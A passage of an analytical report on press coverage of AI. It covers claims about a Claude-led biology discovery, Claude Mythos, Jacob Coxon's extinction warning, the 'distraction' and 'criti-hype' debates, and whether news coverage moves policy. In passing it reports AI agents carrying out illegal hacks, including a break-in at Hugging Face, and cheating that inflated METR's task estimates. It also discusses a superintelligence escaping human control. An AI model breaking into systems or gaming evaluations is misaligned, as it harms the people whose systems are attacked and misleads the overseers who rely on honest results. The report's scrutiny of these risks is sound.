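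Coverage of the announcement often combined claims with quite different levels of evidence. The weakest was that Claude had found a way to edit genes. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic suspected ART "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". The headline of Goel (2026), *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, dropped the doubt, although the article said that nobody knew what the system did and that the research had not been peer reviewed. The Spanish-language *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, from Diario TI, was more careful. It explained that ART resembles CRISPR only in structure, and that this does not show it can cut or edit anything. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. If the announcement caused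 the fall, investors were reacting to a use that nobody had demonstrated.

People disagree about whether the system was new. Diario TI notes that a 2021 journal article had already described such an enzyme in one of these viruses and the DNA next to it, but not the significance of the repeats. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that Anthropic's finding matched his team's work, in a story the Irish Times carried as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. His team had not published any of this, so Anthropic may not have known about it.

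However, Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and other unpublished material. To explain the match, he suggests that Claude might have been trained on his data, or that Anthropic's scientists might have known more beforehand, and guided the search more closely, than "autonomous" suggests. He thinks the second explanation is more likely and told CNN that he cannot prove Anthropic took his work. The Insider reports that Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists had no access to those conversations.

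The paper behind the announcement, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence that Claude worked independently. It reports that session records show Claude recognising the odd repeats by looking directly at the DNA. But all six authors work for Anthropic, and Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, points out that four of them are senior experts in the field. Scientists can help a great deal by choosing a promising place to search and recognising which result deserves a laboratory test.

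It would also be a mistake to dismiss the result because a person got there first. If Mestre's drafts never reached the model, then Claude found in a day something that specialists had considered worth years of study, and that says a lot about its ability even though the discovery wasn't new. Until someone outside the company can check that, an accurate sentence would be:

Anthropic says its scientists had AI agents search DNA databases, and the agents spotted an unusual pattern of unknown function in viruses. A Copenhagen biologist says his team had already found the pattern and had shared the unpublished work with Claude.

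### Whether the press ignored Claude Mythos

Some people think the larger failure is not covering AI developments at all. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Bregman writes that the announcement "didn't even make the front page of a single major news site" that day, and that The Guardian ran a story about a Vogue cover instead.

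Major outlets reported the announcement. Bloomberg Law ran a Bloomberg story, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the next day, and Forbes published an opinion piece by Paulo Carvão, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026). Specialists were faster, with the software developer Simon Willison explaining the decision the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

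Bregman wrote about front pages on one particular day, so none of this disproves his claim. He gives no evidence beyond The Guardian example, and testing the claim would require saved copies of many home pages at several times that day. The press did not ignore Mythos, but the claim that every major site left it off the front page is unproven. How prominently editors place a story affects how many people see it. A Bloomberg article for paying subscribers may reach the people who buy security software without reaching many voters.

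Bregman himself also overstates what AI can do. He describes Mythos as able to hack "anything from power grids to water systems". According to Willison, Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That is alarming, but finding a flaw in an operating system doesn't show that the model can shut off a city's water. Bregman also presents METR's time horizons as the size of task that AI can complete, without mentioning that AI fails at half the tasks of that size.

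### Checking a capability claim

A reporter with an hour to write about a new model cannot repeat the tests but can usually find out who ran them. Companies choose which results to publish, so a score from ARC Prize deserves more confidence than the same score from OpenAI. The reporter should also say what an outside tester depended on the company for, as METR did. Reporters should still include some results that only the developer has checked, because an unreleased model like Mythos may have no others, and waiting for independent confirmation could mean reporting nothing until the model is on sale.

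Test conditions belong in the same sentence as the result. Changing the harness added 37 percentage points to Astra's score, and changing how cheating was treated raised METR's estimate for Sol more than twentyfold. If the conditions appear only near the end of an article, other outlets will copy the number without them.

A number also needs a suitable baseline. For Astra, that was an earlier model under the same conditions, and for the MIT study it was companies that had tried AI. The baseline for a discovery is what specialists already knew, which a reporter can often learn by calling one who has no connection with the company. Comparisons between competitors can also mislead. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention* cites research on election reporting, which found that coverage of who is winning exaggerates the leader's strengths and the stragglers' weaknesses. The institute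 sees the same habit in stories about AI companies.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, include unjustified claims about future progress in their list of pitfalls for AI journalists. Kapoor told the Reynolds Journalism Institute that AI progress does not follow a straight line, so projecting recent gains forward can give a false idea of what comes next. This is good advice against careless extrapolation, but trends are still evidence. METR used one to judge that Sol was probably not far ahead of its rivals, and so rejected the most sensational of its own figures. Reporters can also use trends as evidence if they state how long a trend has lasted and what might break it.

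Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic is stricter, saying in Straight Arrow that a healthy press should concentrate on what is possible now instead of hypotheticals. That would prevent a lot of hype, but it would also leave legislators little time to prepare, since several generations of models may appear in the years it can take to pass a law.

Finally, reporters need to check back on a story after it runs. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five of the results had changed after publication. The reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch for innocent reasons, and suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise one. Until they do,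 reporters can save a copy of the post on launch day and compare it with the live version a week later. Checking back would also help with stories about discoveries. Mestre's account appeared days after Anthropic's announcement, and readers of the first stories will not learn of it from those stories unless the outlets add it.

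## Coverage of catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Reporters can check a test score by asking who ran the test and how, but warnings about catastrophic risk are much harder to check because the systems people fear do not exist yet. They have to rely on arguments, early incidents and the judgement of people who work on the technology, who disagree with each other.

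News coverage can report who gave a warning and what they said, endorse the warning as true or likely, or assess the reasons for and against it. Kommersant's *Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества*, a Russian review of the foreign press, includes examples of endorsement and assessment. A writer in Der Spiegel endorsed the warnings of September 2026. Six months earlier, the writer would probably have dismissed them as publicity through fear, but since then swarms of AI agents had carried out illegal hacks. A writer in The Indian Express assessed one of the warnings and objected that no empirical method can give the probability that an intelligence that does not yet exist will wipe out humanity, but still favoured precautions.

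### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said executives toned this down for the press but admitted their fear in private. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* quotes his view that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

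Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the risk from present models was low, and that he feared a superintelligence produced by AI that improves itself. LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, supported Coxon in a personal capacity.

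The Wall Street Journal and CNN carried Coxon's warning that day, and he later spoke to Fox News, MS NOW and WIRED. Gilmour (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills*, described an unusually broad reaction from liberal and conservative pundits, politicians and investors. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work in the field and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

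Amodei's essay calling for slower development appeared that Saturday and prolonged the coverage. Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News column, reports that he told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei thought there was some chance of things going wrong, but not such a high one.

By then, critics were questioning the motives of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some said the companies wanted regulation to keep their lead over other developers. David Sacks told them on X to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission to slow down, or that their reasons were purely altruistic. In China, the Global Times described American proposals to restrain competition as a cold war plan to hold back Chinese AI.

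Whether a slowdown would protect the leading AI companies depends on its terms. A costly licence that every new developer must buy would keep smaller competitors out, while a limit on the most capable models would bind the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. The accusation that a slowdown protects the leaders is a good reason for reporters to ask who would gain from a particular rule, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

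Talking Points Memo's *Inside a Perfect Storm* observes that claims like Coxon's had circulated around AI companies for years, but that the reaction was larger this time. International Business Times reported that people had viewed the thread tens of millions of times. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* describes two parents questioning Congressman Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey game, and members of a Miami church asking their pastor about AI at Bible study.

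These accounts show that the subject got a lot of attention, but they don't include a count of articles or a poll that asked the same question before and after the coverage. Change Research's April 2026 poll and Pew's June survey could serve as baselines if the pollsters repeated their questions. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the coverage changed many minds or mostly gave already worried people a reason to speak up.

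### Distraction from present harms

Ball (2026) makes a common complaint in the title *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from articles and interviews. "Existential risk" here means the risk of human extinction.

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems.
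2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes now.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but they were powerful in politics long before anyone discussed extinction. Politicians have also kept working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. The second premise is doubtful because concern about one danger may lead people to take others more seriously. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are possible, since work to remove bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, isn't a neutral judge of the argument because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which called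 for a pause in AI development in 2023.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, that tested how such narratives affect readers. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Participants in the main groups each saw five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks, and a third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

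Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows the estimated effect of the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
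|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows should contain negative numbers. The only negative number is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. There was no such fall in the larger third study, where participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

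These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about September 2026, when the warnings were on every channel for weeks. Participants could also rate themselves as worried about every risk at once, but committees and evening news programmes have limited time. If they spend it on extinction, they cannot spend it on workplace surveillance, even if the people who run them care about both.

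O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that institutions have been distracted. Biden's executive order on AI, he says, mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. He adds that Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks while protections against surveillance at work remained inadequate. Swoboda and colleagues cite the same executive order as evidence against distraction, because it covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Both descriptions of the order can be accurate. The disagreement is over whether it would have done more about present harms if nobody had been talking about extinction, which can't be determined from the order's text.

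Some politicians share O'Sullivan's worry. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of present AI can make other existential risks worse. A reporter who investigates AI-generated misinformation, for example, may also be describing something that would make it harder for a country to respond to a pandemic. But present harms and catastrophic risks overlap only partly, so a newsroom with one AI reporter still has to choose which stories to assign.

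### Free advertising

Some critics also complain that coverage of extinction risk, including interviews about it, gives AI companies free advertising. They argue that a machine that could destroy humanity must be very powerful, that businesses and investors pay for power, and that few of them expect the machine to hurt them personally.

Many critics argued after Coxon's post that warnings about catastrophic AI risk help sell AI. Serazio (2026) and Marx both made this argument in their headlines, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* and *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses "criti-hype" to mean exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power.

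Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that such warnings would be terrible marketing. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians were using the warnings to call for hearings and pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the danger.

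Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but he would presumably have written that even if it were one. His proposal is better evidence that he was sincere, since people who want to sell a product rarely suggest a ban on improving it. But a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, and judging whether this one did would require knowing what customers and investors did after hearing it.

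The few reports from businesses are mixed. Hindustan Times quotes a consultant who said executives were wondering whether their employees' fears would slow the adoption of AI. Erez Kaminski, whose company sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, said that about half his customers had raised anxieties about AI that week. A cybersecurity company found that its customers were preparing to be hacked. Three anecdotes are very weak evidence, but if they are typical, some of the commercial benefit went to companies that sell protection from AI rather than to those that sell AI.

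Some warnings are better advertisements than others. When a company announces that its new model is too dangerous for general release, readers learn that the company has something exceptional. When a former employee says that the same company is gambling with people's lives, readers also learn that it may be reckless. A reporter can reduce the advertising value of a warning by asking what the company will do differently because of it and reporting the answer, even if it is "nothing", so that readers can judge for themselves.

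### Recruits and money for the race

A related fear is that people who hear how powerful AI could become will decide to build it. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has spent two decades warning that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind (now Google's AI laboratory) get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

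Altman was teasing an opponent, but he also knew why he had helped found OpenAI. Coxon's description of Anthropic also supports the idea that fear of AI gave people a reason to build it first. He wrote that people there understood the stakes and were racing because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

However, news coverage speeds up the race only if it also attracts more effort than it discourages. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry raise capital. O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence helps explain Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the boom. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in the year after ChatGPT's release, and they think investors put money in because they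 had seen a product that worked.

Altman's example also comes from a time when few people took AGI seriously. Yudkowsky was writing for a small group that included future founders and funders of AI companies, and persuading one of them could make a large difference. By September 2026, AI companies were worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and anyone able to start another had surely heard of superintelligence. A television interview could still encourage a student to apply to Anthropic, or just as easily discourage one, but it was much more likely to reach voters with no plans to build AI.

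The content of coverage also matters. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, reading about the risk of war reduced support for military AI. A story that presents superintelligence as a prize is more likely to attract competitors than one that explains why the winner might not be able to control it.

### Crying wolf

Failed predictions of catastrophe could discredit later warnings, just as hype about a model's abilities can. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilisation through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming. It concludes that demand for such predictions far exceeds the number of actual apocalypses, but adds that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

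A long run of safety is weak evidence against a rare disaster. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its rocket seals fail. NASA's management put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman it was about 1 in 100. Shuttles had flown safely 24 times before. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.99²⁴), so that record could not show that they were wrong.

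Hubinger's estimate has the same problem. If the chance of extinction within a decade is 10%, then humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the decade, and if it does, many people will remember him as a crank. Coxon took a larger risk with his reputation when he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". Many people will remember the date and forget that he said "could". Reporters can help by including the probability whenever they mention the deadline.

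The response to warnings in September 2026 is evidence that the public had not already tired of them. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-writer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the reporters of the Hindustan Times story that "The message never broke containment until now". Daniel Roher's documentary about AI risk, released in March, had less impact than he expected, but in September friends and family began calling him. The message was much the same in both months, but in between, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave people a recent event to connect with the warnings.

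Warnings can lose their audience in other ways too. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raised the concern that people might take the subject less seriously if it reminded them of science fiction, and that political division could lower the quality of the debate. Coxon ran into the second problem. On Fox News he praised President Trump's ability to make a deal with China, and agreed with him that people had exaggerated the dangers of global warming. The praise may have helped Coxon reach conservatives, but Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, cites both remarks as a reason to doubt his judgement.

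### The case for covering the risk

Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no say in how companies built the AI. They can demand precautions only if they know about the risk. Coxon made a version of this argument when he wrote that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". The reputation models suggest that the demand would have to come mainly from voters rather than satisfied users.

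Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If the true chance of extinction were 0.1%, a hundred times smaller than Hubinger's estimate, the expected deaths among 8 billion people would still be 8 million. Price suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

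People who want to dismiss the risk therefore have a heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it. Price criticises the journal Nature for a 2023 editorial telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. In his view, Nature could not have had the expertise to be so certain when leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell were worried.

One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone win an argument by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Price accepts that it can't apply to every far-fetched story, and relies on expertise to decide which ones deserve attention. The main disagreement is over whose expertise to trust. Ball believes working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators, and says most of their predictions have been wrong. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists treat insiders with "wide-eyed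 credulity" and ignore critics, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

Whether insiders are experts depends on what they are talking about. Coxon claimed that people building AI fear it could kill everyone, and that their fear is justified. He was in a good position to know about the first claim, and Hubinger and Marks publicly supported it. Researchers' knowledge of how models behave in tests and how quickly they are improving is relevant to the second. But nobody has watched a superintelligence escape, and skill at training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting politics, biology or war. Price concedes that the Challenger engineers had a much closer connection to the danger, because they had designed the part that failed.

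His principle is a reason for reporters and governments to investigate the risk. It doesn't determine how often editors should put the risk on the front page, and it doesn't justify quoting a number without explaining where it came from.

### What readers had to judge the claims with

Readers could easily find out what Coxon had said, who agreed with him and which incidents had come before. They could also learn that he didn't think current models could cause extinction. He told CNN that the worst they could do was perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure, and International Business Times and NDTV both reported Hubinger's similar view. Bode is therefore unfair to say that Coxon's main concern was that software had already become sentient and was considering killing everyone. But the sentence that spread most widely was about everyone dying by the end of the decade, and people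 who saw only that could easily have made the same mistake.

It was much harder to find out how seriously to take the 10% figure. Big Technology describes such figures as guesses that look mathematical because they are expressed as percentages. The Hindustan Times story called the belief that AI will cause extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. Hoes and Gilardi cite an older survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. These descriptions are compatible, because few experts think extinction is certain and many think it is possible. But a reader who saw only "fringe" would have got a very different impression of the field from one who saw only "more than 10%".

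Readers also needed to know whether AI had begun to improve itself, because Hubinger's fear depended on it. He said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected, while Jones wrote that there was no evidence of it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) had also found no evidence in the record from 2023 to 2025, but that review was almost a year old when Coxon resigned. Big Technology called self-improving AI a research goal that companies were pursuing but might not reach. A reporter could have asked Hubinger which measurements had changed his mind and then shown them to a sceptic.

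Coverage of Coxon was inconsistent. NDTV described him as leaving Anthropic after three years there, although the post it quoted said he had divided that time between Anthropic and OpenAI. Bode says he had been at Anthropic for only four months. The difference matters because Coxon was describing what people at the company said in private, and he would have heard fewer of those conversations in four months than in three years. Bode also complains that the New York Times presented him as a brave whistleblower whose rebellion would "change everything". Presenting him that way endorses him before readers know how much he could have seen.

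*Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) found that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". The Fox News column similarly admitted that journalists had little idea how serious the threat was when the industry could not agree. Some uncertainty was unavoidable, but reporters could have asked Coxon how an AI would get from breaking into a website to killing everyone, and which step he was least sure about. They could also have asked his critics what an AI would have to do before they became worried.

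The news site Zeteo published essays by Soares and Marx on consecutive days, with Soares arguing that the threat was real and Marx that readers should be sceptical. This gave the critic as much prominence as the person giving the warning, which Prospect said rarely happened. But writers of separate essays can each avoid the other's best point. Readers would have learned more if the editor had asked both writers the same questions, including what they expected AI systems to be able to do in a year, so that everyone could later check whose predictions were closer.

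## From news coverage to government action

Jacob Coxon's warning reached churches, field hockey games and members of Congress within weeks. Before a warning like his can make AI safer through government, four things have to happen:

1. Coverage makes more people pay attention to AI.
2. Their attention changes what voters want, or what officials and their advisers worry about.
3. Officials act, for example by passing a law or opening an inquiry.
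4. Developers then find that unsafe conduct costs them more than it used to.

Any of these four steps can fail. Other news can crowd the story out. Voters can become worried about AI and still choose a candidate for other reasons. Officials can side with lobbyists, and a law can arrive too late or carry no penalty. If each step had a 50% chance of succeeding, only one story in 16 would change a developer's incentives. Nobody knows the real chances, and not every story has to go through every step. An official who reads about a loophole in a draft law may close it before any voter has heard of it.

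### Who put AI on Sweden's agenda

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) looked at who was raising the subject of AI in Sweden. They searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three researchers divided these among themselves and recorded whether each was mainly about a short-term risk (such as police relying on racially biased facial recognition), a long-term risk (such as human extinction) or no risk at all.

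The number of pieces rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, and most of the added warnings were about short-term risks. Of the 74 pieces over the whole period, 31 were about short-term risks, 11 about long-term risks and 32 about neither. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 on their own, including eight of the 11 about long-term risks. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of those eight. Politicians wrote 12 or 14 pieces (the paper's totals disagree), three of them about short-term risks and none about long-term risks.

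The pattern suggests that a few professors can get a risk into the newspapers while politicians stay quiet. But Bruinsma and colleagues did not measure whether any reader or minister changed their mind. They cite other Swedish research in which issues that got more news coverage came to seem more important to the public over time, but which found no such effect for issues that got little coverage. The politicians' silence may also mean less than it seems, because Sweden's AI rules come mainly from the European Union.

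Politicians may have good reason to avoid talking about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI makes people harder to mobilise and reduces support for extreme petitions. Politicians who raise AI to win votes may therefore be disappointed, even if the lower polarisation makes it easier for parties to agree on a law.

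### Whether attention changes minds

Few experiments have tested how news about AI affects what people want from government. Of the 251 studies that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reviews, 12.4% used survey experiments, 3.2% analysed news media, and hardly any dealt with AGI.

Several of the experiments are about medicine. In one, with 264 visitors to an American state fair, people had more confidence in an AI diagnosis if they had been told that AI could make one. In another American study, telling people that AI was better than doctors at diagnosis did not make them trust it more. Their trust rose a great deal when the researchers let them choose between a doctor and the AI and nudged them strongly towards the AI. So telling people about AI can change their attitudes, though even a favourable fact may not. Neither study shows what would make someone support a safety law.

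The review also reports that people who follow science news tend to view AI more favourably, while exaggerated portrayals in popular media can make people more anxious. The first finding could simply mean that people who like technology read more about it.

The arms race articles used by Zhang and Dafoe and the extinction headlines used by Hoes and Gilardi are closer to the coverage this report examines. Both experiments found some changes in opinion, but they measured opinion just after people had read the material. A legislator needs to know what voters will still care about at the next election, which these experiments don't show.

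In Change Research's poll, a majority of voters already wanted stricter AI rules five months before Coxon resigned, so public opinion may not be the weakest step between news coverage and government action. If officials were ignoring that majority, more coverage could help by making voters care more about a view they already held.

### Storms, shootings and the Olympics

The best evidence that coverage changes what officials do comes from disaster relief. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, a similar-sized storm had struck India when there was less competing news. Television covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released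 aid.

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Severe disasters get both more coverage and more aid, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of coverage. The study therefore uses accidents of timing, such as whether a disaster happened during the Olympic Games. The Games don't change how deadly a foreign earthquake is, so if disasters during the Games receive less aid, the most likely reason is that they got less television coverage.

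Eisensee and Strömberg also measured how much other news there was by timing the top three items in each evening broadcast. When those items ran 2.4 minutes longer on average over the 40 days after a disaster, the chance that television covered the disaster fell by about four percentage points, and the chance of relief fell by about three. If the lost coverage explains the lost relief, about three-quarters of the disasters that went uncovered because of other news also went without aid as a result. Using both this measure and the Olympics, they estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points, though the margin of error is wide and the true figure could be as low as about 20.

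This large effect applies only to disasters on the edge of being newsworthy. Whatever was on television, victims of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have received aid, and victims of many small floods would have received none. Across all disasters, the average effect was probably no more than 16 points.

The O.J. Simpson trial may have distracted officials as well as journalists. To check whether this explained their results, Eisensee and Strömberg removed the third of each year's disasters that coincided with the most competing news. The estimated effect of coverage stayed about the same but became less precise.

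AI policy is harder to change than disaster relief. An ambassador could declare a disaster alone, and at first the declaration released no more than $25,000 (later $50,000). No industry lobbies against flood relief. In these respects, declaring a disaster is more like opening a Senate inquiry than voting on a contested law, so coverage of AI is more likely to determine whether there is a hearing than whether a law passes.

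Eisensee and Strömberg could not establish why coverage led to government action. It might have led citizens to demand action, or officials might have wanted good publicity. The difference matters for AI because an official who wants publicity can get it from an announcement that changes nothing.

Coverage also favoured certain kinds of disaster. By their estimate, almost 39,000 people had to die in a food shortage to make television coverage as likely as one death in a volcanic eruption. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in 135 million articles published since 2016, with earthquakes, accidents and wildfires receiving more attention than floods and droughts. An AI agent's break-in at a named company is a sudden event that makes news, as an earthquake does. A slow decline in the time developers spend on testing may be more dangerous, but it gives reporters no single event to cover.

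### Euractiv and the EU's AI Act

Advocates of AI journalism often cite Euractiv, a European politics news site. They say, on anecdotal evidence, that its reporting during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act helped keep general-purpose models (then usually called foundation models) covered by the law. Companies can adapt these models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, to many uses.

The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants. The European Parliament later added duties for companies that make foundation models. In autumn 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct. The Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, held the final talks behind closed doors.

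Luca Bertuzzi, Euractiv's technology editor, was well placed to influence the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. IAPP, a professional body for people who work on privacy, called him "a window into the process", and Law Bytes, a Canadian podcast, said he was widely regarded as the leading source on the negotiations. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that he had worked from draft texts that were not public. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, gave an interview to Euractiv's *The Tech Brief* during the talks.

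The timing is also suggestive. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Euractiv reported on 10 November that French opposition was putting the whole law at risk. Amnesty International opened *EU*, its statement against the three governments' position, by saying it was "responding to news" of that position. On 28 November, AI experts sent the German government a letter warning against dropping foundation models, as Verfassungsblog (2023) reports. The decisive session began on 6 December, so press reports had given outsiders nearly four weeks to object to something they could not otherwise have seen.

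But other outlets besides Euractiv covered the dispute. Agence Europe described the three governments' paper in detail, and Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* relies on a copy that Reuters had seen. Amnesty did not say which outlet's reporting it had read.

The Parliament also seems to have needed little persuading. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) shows that members of the Parliament were debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They adopted duties for foundation models in June 2023, and their negotiators walked out when the three governments resisted those duties in November. The negotiators had heard the objection in the talks, so they did not need news coverage to learn of it. Fortune (2023) quotes Axel Voss, a German member, publicly rejecting the governments'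 proposal.

Bertuzzi told Hendrix that the idea of regulating models had matured inside the Parliament, and that researchers at Stanford had played a big part. He did not mention his own articles. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study which found that the Parliament's ways of talking about AI barely changed between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT. This suggests that a burst of attention did not transform its views, although members can change a law's provisions without changing how they talk about AI.

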